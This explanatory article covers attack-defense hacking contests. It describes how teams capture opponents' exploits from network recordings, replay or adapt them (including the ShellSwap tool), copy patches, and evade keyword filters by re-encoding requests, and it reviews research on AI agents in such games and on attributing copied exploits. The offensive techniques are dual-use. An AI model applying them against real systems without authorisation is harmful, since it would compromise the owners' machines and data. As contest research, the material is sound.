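# Exploit capture and patch copying in attack-defense hacking games, and what they do to an AI agent's score

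## How attack-defense games are played and scored

An attack-defense game is a computer-security contest in which every team runs its own copy of the same flawed programs, fixes that copy and breaks into the other teams' copies. It is one form of "capture the flag", or CTF. The flags are secret strings that players steal from each other's machines to prove that a break-in worked. In *Shell We Play A Game?* (2017), Trickel, Disperati and colleagues count their own university contest, iCTF, which began in 2003, among the first such games. Researchers have recently entered AI agents in these games. An agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps without a human choosing each one. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes 23 games between teams of agents.

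Because all the copies are alike, teams can use each other's work. An attack reaches its victim over the network, so the victim can record it (exploit capture) and use it against other teams (replay). Rivals who get to see a team's patch may run it themselves, which is called patch copying, or read it to learn which flaw it fixes. A team's points can therefore come from flaws it found itself or from work it took from an opponent, and the scoreboard does not separate the two.

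In the more common "jeopardy" contests, the organisers publish standalone puzzles and teams earn points by solving them. *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014) likens these contests to a take-home test, since the teams never interact and so cannot record each other's attacks or copy each other's patches.

### Services, flags and rounds

Each team must keep a set of programs running, called its services. Each service does an ordinary job, such as hosting a web forum or delivering mail, but the organisers deliberately write flaws into it. Vigna and colleagues give the example of a small social network where a user's private status message is the flag. Anyone with the user's password can log in and read the message. An attacker has to find an input that makes the program reveal the message without the password, and that input is called an exploit.

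Every team starts with identical services, so a flaw that players find in their own copy exists in all the others too. They can patch their own copy and use the same flaw to attack other teams. A patch is a changed version of the program that closes the flaw and leaves the rest working.

Play runs in rounds, which many organisers call ticks. At the start of each round, the organisers put a new flag into every service, and a team that steals one must submit it to a scoring server before it expires. Last round's flag is worthless, so a team must break in again every round to keep scoring. A working exploit therefore scores points each round until the victim patches. The team also has to send the exploit over the network each time, usually to many victims at once, which gives others more chances to record it.

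### Why a team cannot simply switch off

To stop teams from defending a service by unplugging it, organisers run a program, often called a scorebot, that uses every service as an ordinary customer would and penalises the team if something fails. In the rules in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), written for games between AI agents, a checker tests every 60 seconds whether the service answers, whether its functions work and whether its flag is intact. The team earns 13 points for the round if the service passes, loses 5 if it is unreachable or partly broken, and loses 10 if the flag is missing or altered. Stealing a flag earns 100 or 200 points, depending on how deep into the machine the attacker got.

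The checks also catch patches that close the flaw but break a legitimate function. A team running such a patch loses points every round until someone notices.

For this to work, defenders must not be able to recognise the checker, or they would answer it and refuse everyone else. Vigna and colleagues therefore made the scorebot's connections look as if they came from random, constantly changing teams. On the later platform of Trickel and colleagues, all traffic between teams passes through one router, which replaces the sender's address with its own. The checks take the same route at randomised times. Defenders therefore have to keep answering connections they cannot identify, some of which come from attackers.

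### The rules of the DEF CON 22 final

DEF CON is an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, and its contest is the most prestigious of its kind. The final at DEF CON 22, on 8–10 August 2014, is unusually well documented because the organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, released the recorded traffic and later the scoring database, as *2014 Finals Scorebot SQL Dump* (2015). Yam used both to reconstruct the game in *Strategies Used in Capture-the-Flag Events Contributing to Team Performance* (2016), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

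Twenty teams played 272 five-minute rounds over close to 23 hours. Each team had one small computer with four services: a text-based space-trading game, a web server, a solver for logical constraints and a mail server. A fifth service, Badger, ran on an electronic badge and communicated by radio. The organisers had prepared a sixth but never used it.

The organisers of this game called the secret strings "tokens" and the points on the scoreboard "flags", which can mislead readers who know the more usual terms. Each team began with 2,502 points, 417 for each of the six services, and the team with the most points at the end won.

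In every round 19 points were at stake on each team's copy of each service. If at least one other team stole the flag and handed it in, the owner lost 19 points, however many thieves there were. The thieves shared those points equally, rounded down to whole numbers. With *k* thieves, each received 19/*k* without the fraction:

| Teams that robbed the same service in the round | Points for each | Left over |
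|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 19 | 1 | 0 |

The figure of 19 is the number of teams minus one. *scrimmage dc22 gamebox*, shysec's practice server that copies these rules, uses that formula to set the stake for any number of teams. Even if all the other teams steal from the same team, each still gets a whole point.

According to Yam, the leftover points went to the organisers. Most of them probably came back into play, because the twenty results in Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Final Scores* (2014) add up to 49,956, only 84 short of the 50,040 points the teams started with. The game was in effect zero-sum, so a team could gain only what others lost.

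Sharing the stake makes an exploit worth much more to a team that has it alone. Suppose one team can rob all 19 rivals through one service. It takes 361 points a round. Now one of those rivals copies the exploit and robs the same victims. On the 18 victims that the two have in common, the first team's income falls from 342 points a round to 162. The victims notice no difference, since they lose 19 points either way. (The rules for AI agents in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* list fixed amounts for each capture instead.)

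Timing also mattered, because each team had a separate pool of points for each service, and a pool could run out. A team that lost 19 points a round on its mail server, and won none back there, would empty its 417-point pool in the 22nd round, after less than two hours. Teams that exploited its mail server after that would gain no points. Stolen points went into the attacker's pool for the same service, where other teams could steal them again.

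The number of thefts is therefore a poor guide to the score. ROPtimus Prime's *A BS Analysis Based on Legit Data* (2014), an outside audit of the previous year's final, played under much the same sharing rule, counted 18,880 stolen flags that teams had submitted. For 6,089 of them, nearly a third, no points changed hands, probably because the victim had none left or too few to give every thief a whole one.

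A team whose service failed the organisers' check lost 19 points for the round, the same as for a theft, and these points went to the teams whose copy of that service was up. If only one team was down, each of the other 19 got one point. A team that could not stop an attack therefore saved no points by switching the service off. Doing so only spread its 19 points across the other teams instead of giving them to the attackers, which might still appeal to a team with one close rival.

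*Capture the Flag* (Genovese, 2016), a talk by one of the organisers, lists "Downtime vs. Being Hacked" among the ways players game the rules. By then the penalty for downtime had doubled to two points for each other team, or 38 points with twenty teams. Yam found that a team's uptime at DEF CON 22 correlated strongly with its final standing, while the number of flags it lost correlated only weakly. This evidence comes from one event with twenty teams, and strong teams may simply be good at keeping programs running.

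The winner, Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), finished with 11,263 points, ahead of the Taiwanese team HITCON with 7,833. HackingForChiMac came last with 546, 417 of them for the sixth service, where nobody could steal anything. PPP's total understates what the team could do, because it had a working exploit for Badger before the end of the second day but a programming error by the organisers prevented it from scoring there.

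### What a packet capture contains

Computers send data over a network in small packets. Each packet carries a piece of the content, the addresses of the sender and receiver, and port numbers, which indicate the program it is meant for. A packet capture, or pcap file, records these packets and the time of each. Free software can reassemble the packets of one connection to show every byte that the attacker and the service sent each other. If the attacker did not disguise the stolen flag, it is readable in the service's reply.

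At DEF CON 22 these recordings came to 285 gigabytes, split into files of about five minutes each. Every team had its own range of addresses, so Yam could tell from the address which team had sent a packet. On the platform of Trickel and colleagues, the router hides the sender, so a victim can see an attack but not who made it. The DEF CON recordings had gaps. Some conversations appeared in one team's files but not the other's, perhaps because the recording system could not keep up, and Badger's radio traffic never reached the recording system.

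An exploit is input to a program running on the victim's machine. Attackers can scramble that input or spread it over several steps, but every byte needed to trigger the flaw still has to reach the machine. This holds even in those editions of iCTF where teams gave their exploits to the organisers, who launched them for the teams. The victim does not receive the attacker's script or the reasoning behind it. Turning a recording of the attack into a usable exploit can take anything from a simple resend to hours of study.

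The organisers decide whether the victim can look at the recording straight away. Under Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Finals 2013 Rules* (2013), players had no administrator rights on the machine that ran their services, and they fetched their traffic from a separate server after a ten-minute delay. In the slides *Defcon22 Final Traffic Analysis*, Jeffxx, a HITCON player, gives the delay at DEF CON 22 the following year as 15 minutes, which is three rounds.

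Any flag in the file had expired by the time a victim could open it, so the file was useful only for learning how the attack worked. The delay also gave the first team to attack a head start. If only one team could exploit a service, and it stole flags from all 19 rivals, it would collect up to 1,083 points in three rounds before anyone saw how the attack worked. For comparison, PPP finished 3,430 points ahead of HITCON.

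### Two channels of leakage: traffic and patches

Attack traffic leaks because an attack always has to reach the machine it targets. Organisers can delay the recordings or remove the sender's identity, and some have further limited what a victim sees.

A patch, by contrast, sits on the defender's own machine, and the game can go on without opponents having a copy. Rivals can test a patched service from outside and may notice that an old exploit has stopped working, but they see the patch itself only if the organisers publish it or if they break in. The 2013 rules detail how teams obtain traffic but contain no provision for sharing patches. At today's DEF CON final, the organisers publish every team's patches and anyone may copy them, according to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), an account by one of the players. Some teams have responded by hiding back doors in their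 own patches to catch whoever installs them.

Games differ in which traffic and patches they let players see, and how soon. Information can also leak in ways the organisers didn't plan. At DEF CON 22, the organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, showed spectators a large animated display in which each successful attack flew as a projectile from one team's box to another's. On Saturday morning, the colour of each attack's line showed which service was under attack. The organisers then learned that at least one team had assigned a player to watch the screen, which they regarded as a forbidden form of defense. From that afternoon, they made the colours random.

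## Capturing an opponent's exploit and replaying it

Replaying a captured exploit, which some players call "reflection" or "ricochet", takes more work for some exploits than for others. In a slide titled "Easy replay", Jeffxx describes a flaw in a web server at DEF CON 22 that let anyone request files outside the server's public folder, including the file with the flag. That file was in the same place on every team's machine, so a copied request worked without any changes.

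Other exploits contain details specific to the first attacker, such as the address of the machine that should receive the flag. The copying team has to find and replace these details.

A team may also use the recorded exploit only to learn where the flaw is, then write its own, which may share almost no bytes with the original. This kind of copying is very hard to spot afterwards. *Your Exploit is Mine* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports that PPP searched its traffic for flaws it did not yet know about, and that this helped it win at DEF CON in 2013 and 2014.

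### Finding the attack in the traffic

Companies often look for attacks with an intrusion detection system, which compares traffic with signatures, or patterns taken from known attacks. As Yam points out, this is unlikely to work in an attack-defense game. The organisers wrote the services for the event, so there are no known attacks on them to take signatures from.

But whatever the exploit looks like, it has to get the flag out, and the defender knows its own flag. A team can read its flag at the start of each round and search its outgoing traffic for that string. At DEF CON 22 the flags were random strings of 26 letters and digits, so searching for anything in that format, rather than the exact flag, would have produced many false alarms. The traffic recordings arrived 15 minutes late, so HITCON kept a list of its expired flags and noted when each one leaked.

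The method works as long as attackers leave the stolen flags readable, and most did. For 15 of the 20 teams, Yam found at least 96% of the flags each team had submitted in the traffic, either in plain text or in a common encoding that anyone can reverse. He did this even though the scoring database held only every other character of each flag.

Once a team has found a leaked flag, it reassembles the connection that carried the flag. The attacker's half of the conversation usually contains the exploit. Yam wrote a script to do this for each team's first successful attack on each service, and it missed only one exploit, which Blue-Lotus used against the mail server. In that case, the script returned a few commands that the attacker had typed after breaking in, and Yam had to search for the earlier exploit by hand.

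The flag can leave over a different connection from the one that carried the exploit. Ten of the twenty teams used callbacks, in which the exploit makes the victim's machine open a new connection to the attacker and send the flag over it. The team raon_ASRT left a small script on its victims' machines that sent out the flag every minute without another exploit. PPP broke into the constraint solver service, planted a link there to the web server's flag, and then fetched the flag through the web server. A victim that copied only the web request would have had an exploit that fails on any machine without the planted link.

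### Telling an attack from ordinary use

*Development of a framework for Attack/Defense Capture the Flag competition*, Canitano's 2021–22 master's thesis, describes a game in which some outgoing flags are legitimate, because the organisers' server (the checker) regularly retrieves them to confirm that they are still in place. The checker uses login details that the teams do not have, but its packets arrive with the same sender address as everyone else's. A team therefore has to look at how the sender got the flag to tell a check from an attack. A normal request after a valid login probably came from the checker, while a request with a field far longer than the program expects is probably an attack.

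Attackers make this easier by attacking more often than they need to. With 19 rivals running four services each, a team needs 76 successful attacks a round to hit every target once, but PPP averaged about 310 attacks. Each victim thus received several copies of the same exploit and could compare them to see which bytes changed between attempts.

The team then replaces whatever was specific to the first attacker and tests the exploit on an unpatched copy of its own service. If it retrieves the flag, it should work against any other team that has not patched.

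### Tools for reading traffic and repeating attacks

Because the flags change every round, a team that replays exploits needs to automate its attacks. Canitano names Destructive Farm, which launches a team's exploits each round and submits the flags, and two programs for examining traffic, Caronte and Flower. Teams were already automating their attacks at DEF CON 22. Yam charted two rounds near the end of the first day and found regular bursts of attack traffic from three of the top five teams.

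Team Europe wrote *Tulip*, which builds on Flower, for the first International Cyber Security Challenge. A player can use it to pick out the traffic for one service and generate a short Python program that repeats a recorded attack. It also unpacks compressed web traffic and works with Suricata, a free intrusion detection system. Traffic analysis still "plays a central role" at the DEF CON final, as SRLabs put it in 2025.

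Language models might do some of the reading. *Scout* (2025), a system for searching digital evidence, passes a recording to a language model one packet at a time. Its developers chose Llama 3.3 70B because it gave more detailed analysis than other models, but they warn that language models often report things that are not there. *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?* (2026) distinguishes between reading a single packet correctly, linking packets into a conversation, and judging what the conversation means. It adds that a model's explanation can sound convincing and still contradict the recording.

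To capture an exploit, the model has to follow whole network conversations, because an attack can span many packets that look harmless individually. Invented findings probably do less damage here than in a criminal investigation, because a team can run the supposed exploit against its own copy of the service and see within seconds whether it works.

### When a plain replay fails

A recording is a fixed string of bytes, so replaying it fails if the service requires different input the second time. Some services begin each session by sending a random number that the client must include in its messages. The recording contains the old number, so the service rejects it. The copying team has to write a program that reads the new number and includes it in the messages.

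Encrypted sessions cause a similar problem. The victim may be able to read the attack, since its own copy of the service decrypts it, but the victim has to encrypt the exploit again for each new target.

Many operating systems also load a program at a different, random place in memory each time it starts, so an exploit that sends the program to a fixed memory address will usually fail. Attackers can get around this by making the program reveal one address and calculating the others from it, but a recording of the attack contains only the addresses that were right for that victim at that time.

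Replaying an exploit that relies on a callback can waste the copying team's time and also help a rival. If the team resends the exploit unchanged, the new victim's machine sends its flag to the first attacker, who can submit it.

### ShellSwap: replacing the end of a captured exploit

Bao and colleagues built ShellSwap, a program that automates one kind of adaptation. It handles exploits that take control of a program and then run shellcode, a short piece of the attacker's own machine code. The first part of such an exploit steers the program to the flaw, and the shellcode does what the attacker wants, such as sending the flag somewhere. ShellSwap keeps the first part and replaces the shellcode.

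Simply overwriting the old code with the new often fails. Bao and colleagues give the example of a program that sets aside room for 20 characters but accepts up to 50, so a long input spills into neighbouring memory. The program changes some of the memory before the code runs, leaving three usable gaps of 20, 8 and 10 bytes. The replacement code is 26 bytes long, so it does not fit into any one of them.

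ShellSwap first runs the captured exploit in isolation and records every instruction the program executes until the attacker's code takes over. It then uses symbolic execution to work out which conditions the input had to meet for the program to follow that path. Symbolic execution treats the input bytes as unknowns and collects the constraints that each step puts on them.

Next, ShellSwap looks for the parts of memory that the attacker controls and fits the new code into them. If none of them is large enough to hold all of it, ShellSwap cuts the code into pieces and adds instructions that jump from one piece to the next. In the example, it splits the code into three pieces.

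The new code can also violate one of the recorded conditions. For example, if the program stops reading its input at a zero byte and the new code has one near the beginning, the program will stop early and may never reach the flaw. ShellSwap then identifies the broken condition, lets the program take the other branch at that point, and searches for a way back to the original path. It checks that it can still trigger the flaw before it tries to fit the code in again.

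Bao and colleagues tested ShellSwap on 11 flawed programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran between automated hacking systems. They paired each of 20 exploits for these programs with each of 5 pieces of replacement code, making 100 cases. ShellSwap produced a working exploit in 88 of them, compared with 31 for an earlier method that looks for a single gap large enough for the whole code.

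| How ShellSwap fitted the new code | Working exploits | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting it across gaps in memory | 57 | 20 seconds |
| Also changing the program's path | 31 | 2.6 hours |

All 12 failures came from four of the programs, and all five attempts on one of them, Overflow_Parking, failed. Longer code failed more often. The shortest piece, at 22 bytes, worked with 19 of the 20 exploits. The two longest, both 37 bytes, worked with 17 and 15, and the worse of the two contained a zero byte. Bao and colleagues also tested a 19-byte loader that fetches the rest of the code over the network. It also worked with 19 of the 20 exploits, but the victim's machine must accept more data after the break-in, which a firewall may prevent.

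Rounds at DEF CON 22 lasted five minutes, so a team could use a 20-second result within the same round. A result that takes 2.6 hours would arrive 31 rounds later, when many victims might have patched.

The 88% success rate covers only the rewriting. Bao and colleagues generated the exploits with the organisers' tools and edited each one by hand to end in shellcode, so ShellSwap did not have to find them in a mass of traffic. ShellSwap also relies on the captured exploit working every time someone resends it, which means it cannot handle one-time values or exploits that must first obtain a memory address. It cannot adapt attacks without shellcode either, although some of these, like the web request at DEF CON 22, are easy to copy anyway.

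### Using a capture to defend

The victim can also use the recording to protect itself. It runs the attack against a private copy of the service, finds where the program goes wrong and fixes that spot. Bao and colleagues suggest that ShellSwap could help by replacing the attacker's code with harmless code that reports what is happening.

Filtering is usually faster than patching. The team puts a small program in front of the service to reject any request containing a string seen in the attack. HITCON first blocked keywords this way and then quickly patched the service itself, and Jeffxx lists this among the keys to winning.

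A filter blocks one way of writing the attack but leaves the flaw open. PPP noticed that most teams were relying on keyword filters and got past them by writing the same request in other encodings. It also used the planted link described above, so the web request didn't have to contain the forbidden words. When HITCON blocked a function that attackers used to run commands, PPP switched to code that opened the flag file directly. Hasty patches could also leave a flaw open. Dragon Sector found that some teams' patched mail servers still had a one-byte error and wrote a second exploit for it.

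Yam describes another defense that depends on spotting flags in outgoing traffic. The team changes the flag before it leaves, so the attacker submits an invalid string. If the organisers' checker reads the flag over the network, the team must still send the checker the correct one.

The Cyber Grand Challenge provides an example of attack and filtering between machines. In its final, on 4 August 2016, seven autonomous systems defended their own services and attacked each other's, as Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues, in *Xandra an Autonomous Cyber Battle System for the Cyber Grand Challenge*, recount. Wiens (2017), in *DARPA CGC Recap*, a thread on the security mailing list Dailydave, describes an exchange between two of the systems:

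1. One system broke into a service with its own machine code and disguised the memory address from which it was stealing secret data.
2. The other installed a patch as soon as the rules allowed. The patch stopped the program from running code in the part of memory that the attacker was using.
3. The attacker rebuilt its exploit out of fragments of code already present in the program. This got past the patch, but the memory address now crossed the network undisguised.
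4. The defender installed a network filter that blocked the first few bytes of that address, and the attack stopped working.

According to Wiens, all this took less time than very good human players would have needed to write the first exploit. The defender seems to have analyzed the attacks and responded to them, though this is less certain for the patch than for the filter. The patch was part of a standard set of changes that this team applied to some of its programs, so the system might have installed it without analyzing the attack. The filter matched bytes that had appeared in the traffic, which is hard to explain unless the system had used the recording. Wiens was writing from memory a year later, and he stressed that nobody outside the systems knew why they had acted as they did, not even some of the teams that built them.

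In a reply in the same thread, the security researcher Aitel (2017) complained that letting the systems see each other's attacks "corrupts the data a bit". He wanted to know which flaws each system had found on its own, but could not tell those from the ones it had seen others use.

### Two teams or twenty

A team that discovers a flaw can patch its own copy before it attacks, so that nobody can use the exploit against it. In a match between two teams, the victim then has no one to replay the exploit against, and its recording of the attack helps only its defense.

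In a game with *N* teams, a victim that captures an exploit can replay it against *N* − 2 teams besides the one that first used it, minus any that have patched. A two-team game has no such additional targets, and a twenty-team game has 18. In the earlier DEF CON 22 example, these 18 teams are the shared victims, worth 162 points a round to the copying team.

The two-team case depends on the attacker having patched, and AI agents do not always manage this. In *Cybersecurity AI*, each team had one agent for attack and another for defense, working simultaneously on identical machines. In the match on the Juggler machine, Team 1's attacking agent broke into the opponent's machine, while its defending agent neither found nor fixed any flaw in its own. Team 2 might have been able to send the same attack back, but it would have had to act quickly because the matches lasted only 15 minutes. Players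 at DEF CON 22 waited that long for a single traffic recording, but Team 2's defending agent had full administrator access to its machine and so could have recorded the traffic itself.

The possible gain was also smaller than in a game with rounds, because each match offered only two flags and a team could score each one only once. The model-against-model matches in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* also have only two sides, but they last 20 minutes and cover ten services.

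Even in a game with many teams, a captured exploit gets fewer flags as teams fix the flaw. At DEF CON 22, HackingForChiMac used essentially the same exploit against the web server until near the end of the game. After round 89, the team no longer got flags from some teams that PPP was still exploiting. PPP had switched to new versions of its exploit, and a team that wanted to keep up by copying had to keep capturing them.

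## Telling a copied exploit from an independent one

The provenance of an exploit or patch is whether the team that used it found it alone or took it from an opponent. The scoring database of DEF CON 22 lists the flags that each team handed in, with the round and the victim, but does not record provenance, so researchers have to infer it from other evidence. A copy should resemble the original, and the copying team should have used it later, after a chance to see the original. Even all of this together does not prove copying, because the team may have finished its own exploit before it looked at anyone else's.

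Yam tried to find out how much copying went on at DEF CON 22 by joining the recorded traffic to the database.

### How Yam compared the exploits

The database recorded the round in which a team submitted each flag, so Yam knew which part of the traffic to search for the flag and the exploit that captured it. Since a team might send the same exploit thousands of times, he compared only each team's first successful exploit against each service. That left 68 exploits: 19 against the space-trading game (eliza), 20 against the web server (wdub), 16 against the constraint solver (justify) and 13 against the mail server (imap).

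He could not compare these byte by byte, because one extra blank line shifts everything after it. He first tried edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, but extra blank lines still made near-identical exploits look different. He settled on dynamic time warping, which compares series that run at different speeds, such as two recordings of the same spoken word.

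The method treats each byte as a number. It pairs the bytes of the two exploits in order, may pair one byte with several neighbours in the other exploit, and adds up the differences within the pairs. The distance is the smallest total that any such pairing can reach. In the usual form, if *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are bytes of the two exploits, the cost of matching the first *i* bytes of one with the first *j* bytes of the other is:

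*D*(*i*, *j*) = |*a*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ| + the smallest of *D*(*i*−1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j*−1) and *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1)

For example, the series 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 have an edit distance of 2 but a distance of zero under this measure, because the single 2 can pair with all three 2s. The measure suits exploits padded with long runs of one character, since matching a run of 200 with a run of 300 adds nothing to the distance.

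Longer exploits have more room to differ, so Yam divided each distance by the median length of the exploits against that service. He then plotted the results for all pairs of teams in order of size and looked for the first clear gap. For eliza, the gap came at 0.02, and he treated pairs below it as similar.

Dynamic time warping did not work for the mail server because the exploits were text commands containing names that changed with every attempt. Yam sorted them by hand according to the sequence of commands. More generally, the method treats the letters "a" and "b" as almost the same because their byte values differ by one, although swapping them could break an exploit. Yam suggests that a later study compare what exploits do instead.

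### Which teams' exploits matched

Yam sorted the exploits for the first three services by their distance from PPP's, and calls each resulting group a variant. Combining his list of variants with his table of first successes gives this picture:

| Service | Variant | Teams | First of them to score on the service | Round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eliza | A | 15 | raon_ASRT | 36 |
| eliza | B | 4 | HITCON | 32 |
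| wdub | A | 16 | HITCON | 54 |
| wdub | B | 2 | Gallopsled | 226 |
| wdub | C | 2 | penthackon | 66 |
| justify | A | 10 | PPP | 155 |
| justify | B | 2 | raon_ASRT | 166 |
| justify | C | 2 | StratumAuhuur | 206 |
| justify | D | 2 | Gallopsled | 225 |
| imap | A | 9 | HITCON | 93 |
| imap | B | 4 | raon_ASRT | 110 |

Yam concludes that teams copied each other, and that the first team to exploit a service was probably the source. He names HITCON as the likely source for wdub, imap and the smaller eliza group, and PPP for justify.

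He also names PPP for the larger eliza group, but his own table contradicts this. PPP first scored on eliza in round 51, after four other teams in the group: raon_ASRT (round 36), Blue-Lotus (43), CodeRed (44) and More Smoked Leet Chicken (46). If the other 14 teams did copy from a single source, raon_ASRT is the better candidate.

Using the order of first successes to identify copiers also depends on Yam's stated assumption that teams used an exploit as soon as it worked. A team that found a flaw early but held its exploit back would look like a copier.

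### Would independent exploits look different?

Two teams that attack the same flaw may have to send nearly the same input. If the 16 similar wdub exploits all used the web server flaw that Jeffxx filed under "Easy replay", they would probably have looked alike even if nobody had copied.

Yam had no pair of exploits that he knew were independent, so he could not measure how similar independent exploits usually are. The gaps in his plots separate different ways of attacking a service, but they don't show whether two teams that attacked in the same way developed their exploits independently. Researchers could measure the usual similarity by giving one service to several teams working in isolation and computing the distances between their exploits.

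Exploits in the same smaller group may also differ a good deal from each other, because Yam assigned the variants by their distance from PPP's exploit. Two exploits can be equally far from PPP's and far from each other, just as two towns that are each 50 kilometres from a third can be 100 kilometres apart. Yam also plotted all pairs of exploits, but he didn't use that plot to assign the variants.

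Teams may also have started from the same public code. Yam searched for exact copies of four publicly available pieces of shellcode and found none, but this search would have missed a copy with even one byte changed.

The sender's address doesn't always identify the attacker either. According to Jeffxx, PPP built a framework for launching attacks through weaker teams' machines, so a weak team that seems to be repeating PPP's exploit may actually be PPP. Yam linked exploits to the flags each team handed in, which should have prevented some of these mistakes.

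Comparing only the teams' first exploits can miss a lot of copying. Each service had more than one flaw, so a team could start with its own exploit and copy a second one later. A team that rewrote a captured exploit could also end up in a different group from the team it copied. Yam found only 51% of the flags HITCON had handed in, so the first HITCON exploit he could see may not have been the first the team used.

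### What the timing adds

The best evidence of copying in Yam's data comes from the web server, though he does not discuss it. HITCON first scored there in round 54 and PPP in round 60. In round 63, eight more teams scored there for the first time, all with the same variant as PPP.

That three-round gap exactly matches the delay on the recorded traffic. According to the organisers' instructions, which Jeffxx reproduces, a new recording appeared every 15 minutes. Teams could therefore see a new attack at about the same time, and several copying teams might well start in the same round. Eight independent discoveries within five minutes are much less likely.

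Another common cause could still explain the jump, such as the organisers changing the service just before round 63. The timing after HITCON's attack also does not quite match copying. Its victims should have been able to read the attack by round 57, but no new team scored until PPP did in round 60. Perhaps HITCON hid the attack better or aimed it at fewer teams.

Exploits for eliza, the space-trading game, spread much more slowly. Of the 16 teams with the common wdub variant, 14 had scored within 80 minutes of HITCON. The 15 teams in the larger eliza group took 82 rounds, or almost seven hours of play. This agrees with Jeffxx, who lists the eliza exploits of HITCON and "korea" as hard to replay but says that quickly finding and replaying other teams' wdub and imap exploits was one of the keys to winning.

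He also lists PPP's justify exploit as hard to replay, which is some evidence against Yam's reading. HITCON scored on justify with the same variant seven rounds after PPP. It either copied an exploit that one of its own players considered hard to copy or independently wrote a very similar one.

Timing can also be misleading. On the mail server, raon_ASRT first scored in round 110, and four more teams followed three rounds later. Only shellphish used raon_ASRT's variant. The other three teams, PPP, Blue-Lotus and StratumAuhuur, used the variant that HITCON had been using since round 93. They may have copied HITCON's older attack, or raon_ASRT's attack may have alerted them to a flaw that they exploited in their own way.

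At least one team says it copied exploits. Stratum 0's *DEF CON 22 Capture The Flag* (2014), an account by players from StratumAuhuur, describes "half-automated scans of pcap files" for leaked flags and other teams' exploits, after which the players patched their services or replayed the attacks. StratumAuhuur was among the eight teams that first scored on wdub in round 63, but the account does not say which exploits the team replayed, so it does not show whether the team copied its wdub exploit.

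### Identical attacks at DEF CON 21

Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) had already studied traffic from the previous year's final in *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*. They were interested in attribution, or working out who is behind an attack, and the contest was useful because the recordings show which team sent the traffic.

The researchers fingerprinted the data sent in each connection, so two attacks counted as the same only if every byte matched. They called an attack "deceptive" if several teams sent the same data to the same victim. Just under 35% of the distinct attacks met this definition. Counting repeats, almost 90% of all attacks came from a team that was not the first to send that data to that victim.

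This method requires an exact match, which is stricter than Yam's measure, so it misses any copy that a team adapted. It can also overcount copies, because two teams that send a service the same short, harmless request would match perfectly, and the study describes no check that an attack had stolen a flag. The study's label also implies an intention to mislead, though a copying team may only want points.

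Nunes and colleagues then trained a program to guess the attacking team from the attack. It was right 37% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing, and most of its errors involved attacks that several teams had used. Accuracy fell to 34% when they trained it only on attacks by the first team to use each piece of data, and rose to 42% when they kept attacks by the three teams that used each piece most often. So knowing which team used an exploit first was little help in guessing which team was using it near the end of the game, as one would expect if exploits passed from team to team.

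In a follow-up, *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016), Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues added explicit rules about replay, based on factors such as which team had used an exploit first, last or most often. These rules shortened the list of suspects for each attack and raised accuracy to 62%. The researchers still assumed that the first team to use an exploit had originated it, and they had no independent record to check this against.

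### What the correlations with final rank measure

Yam also calculated the Pearson correlation between various measures of play and final rank. This correlation runs from −1 to +1 and is near zero when two quantities have no straight-line relationship. Because rank 1 is the best, a negative correlation means that teams with more of the measured quantity tended to finish higher.

| Measure | Correlation with rank | Higher-placed teams tended to |
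|---|---|---|
| Flags handed in | −0.73 | steal more flags |
| Average round of first successful exploit | 0.72 | score on services earlier |
| Average round of patching | 0.72 | patch earlier |
| Uptime | −0.71 | keep services running more |
| Flags lost | 0.36 | lose somewhat fewer flags |
| Share of handed-in flags visible in traffic | 0.21 | hide slightly more flags |

Twenty teams are too few for fine distinctions. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% interval is about 0.41 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.72, and about −0.10 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.36. The first four measures probably were associated with a better rank, though skilled teams may just do well on all of them. The last two correlations could easily be due to chance.

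None of these measures separates copied exploits from original ones. Yam calls the second one "exploit development time", but it records only when a team first handed in a flag. The eight teams that appeared on wdub in round 63 all get the same credit for speed, whether they found the flaw themselves or took the exploit from a recording of PPP's attack. The table therefore cannot show whether copying helped a team's rank.

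Yam's average for how quickly a team exploited services also depends on how many it could exploit, because he entered round 273, one past the end of the game, for any service the team never exploited. He inferred that a team had patched a service when thefts from it stopped. Binja lost only 16 flags in the whole game, and nobody stole any from three of its services. But those services were up only intermittently, so Yam could not tell whether Binja had patched them, and he counted them as unpatched.

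The number of flags a team steals can understate the value of an exploit that other teams lack. raon_ASRT submitted 1,589 flags, the second-highest total, but finished seventh, while Dragon Sector finished third with 778, despite losing more flags than raon_ASRT. Teams that steal the same flag split its points, which could explain much of the difference if many other teams were stealing the same flags as raon_ASRT. Dragon Sector's better uptime will also have helped.

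### What would be stronger evidence

Yam's data would support a better test than the one he ran. For each suspected copy, a researcher could check whether the exploit had reached the team's own machine at least three rounds before the team first used it. If it had not, the team could not have learned it from the recordings. In the larger eliza group of 15 teams, raon_ASRT scored first and Blue-Lotus scored next, seven rounds later, so all 14 other teams scored late enough to have copied the exploit. For them, the test would depend on which teams raon_ASRT had attacked.

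Teams may also get exploits from sources other than recordings. Yam found many packets passing between a HackingForChiMac computer and one belonging to More Smoked Leet Chicken. They looked like encrypted file-sharing traffic, and he could not explain them. He suggests that one team may have broken into the other's computer or the two may have been cooperating. Teams that trade exploits privately would leave no sign of capture.

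Details that an exploit does not need can be better evidence of copying than its commands, which the flaw may dictate. For example, each command to the mail server carries a label that the sender can choose freely. Yam's two imap variants use different styles: one counts a049, a050, a051, while the other uses labels such as 000b and 000c. If two teams used the same unusual labels, that would suggest copying, though they might have used the same programming library. Some choices are also too common to be good evidence. CodeRed and Routards both had stolen flags sent to port 1337, but many players would pick that number independently because it is a hackers' spelling of "leet", or elite.

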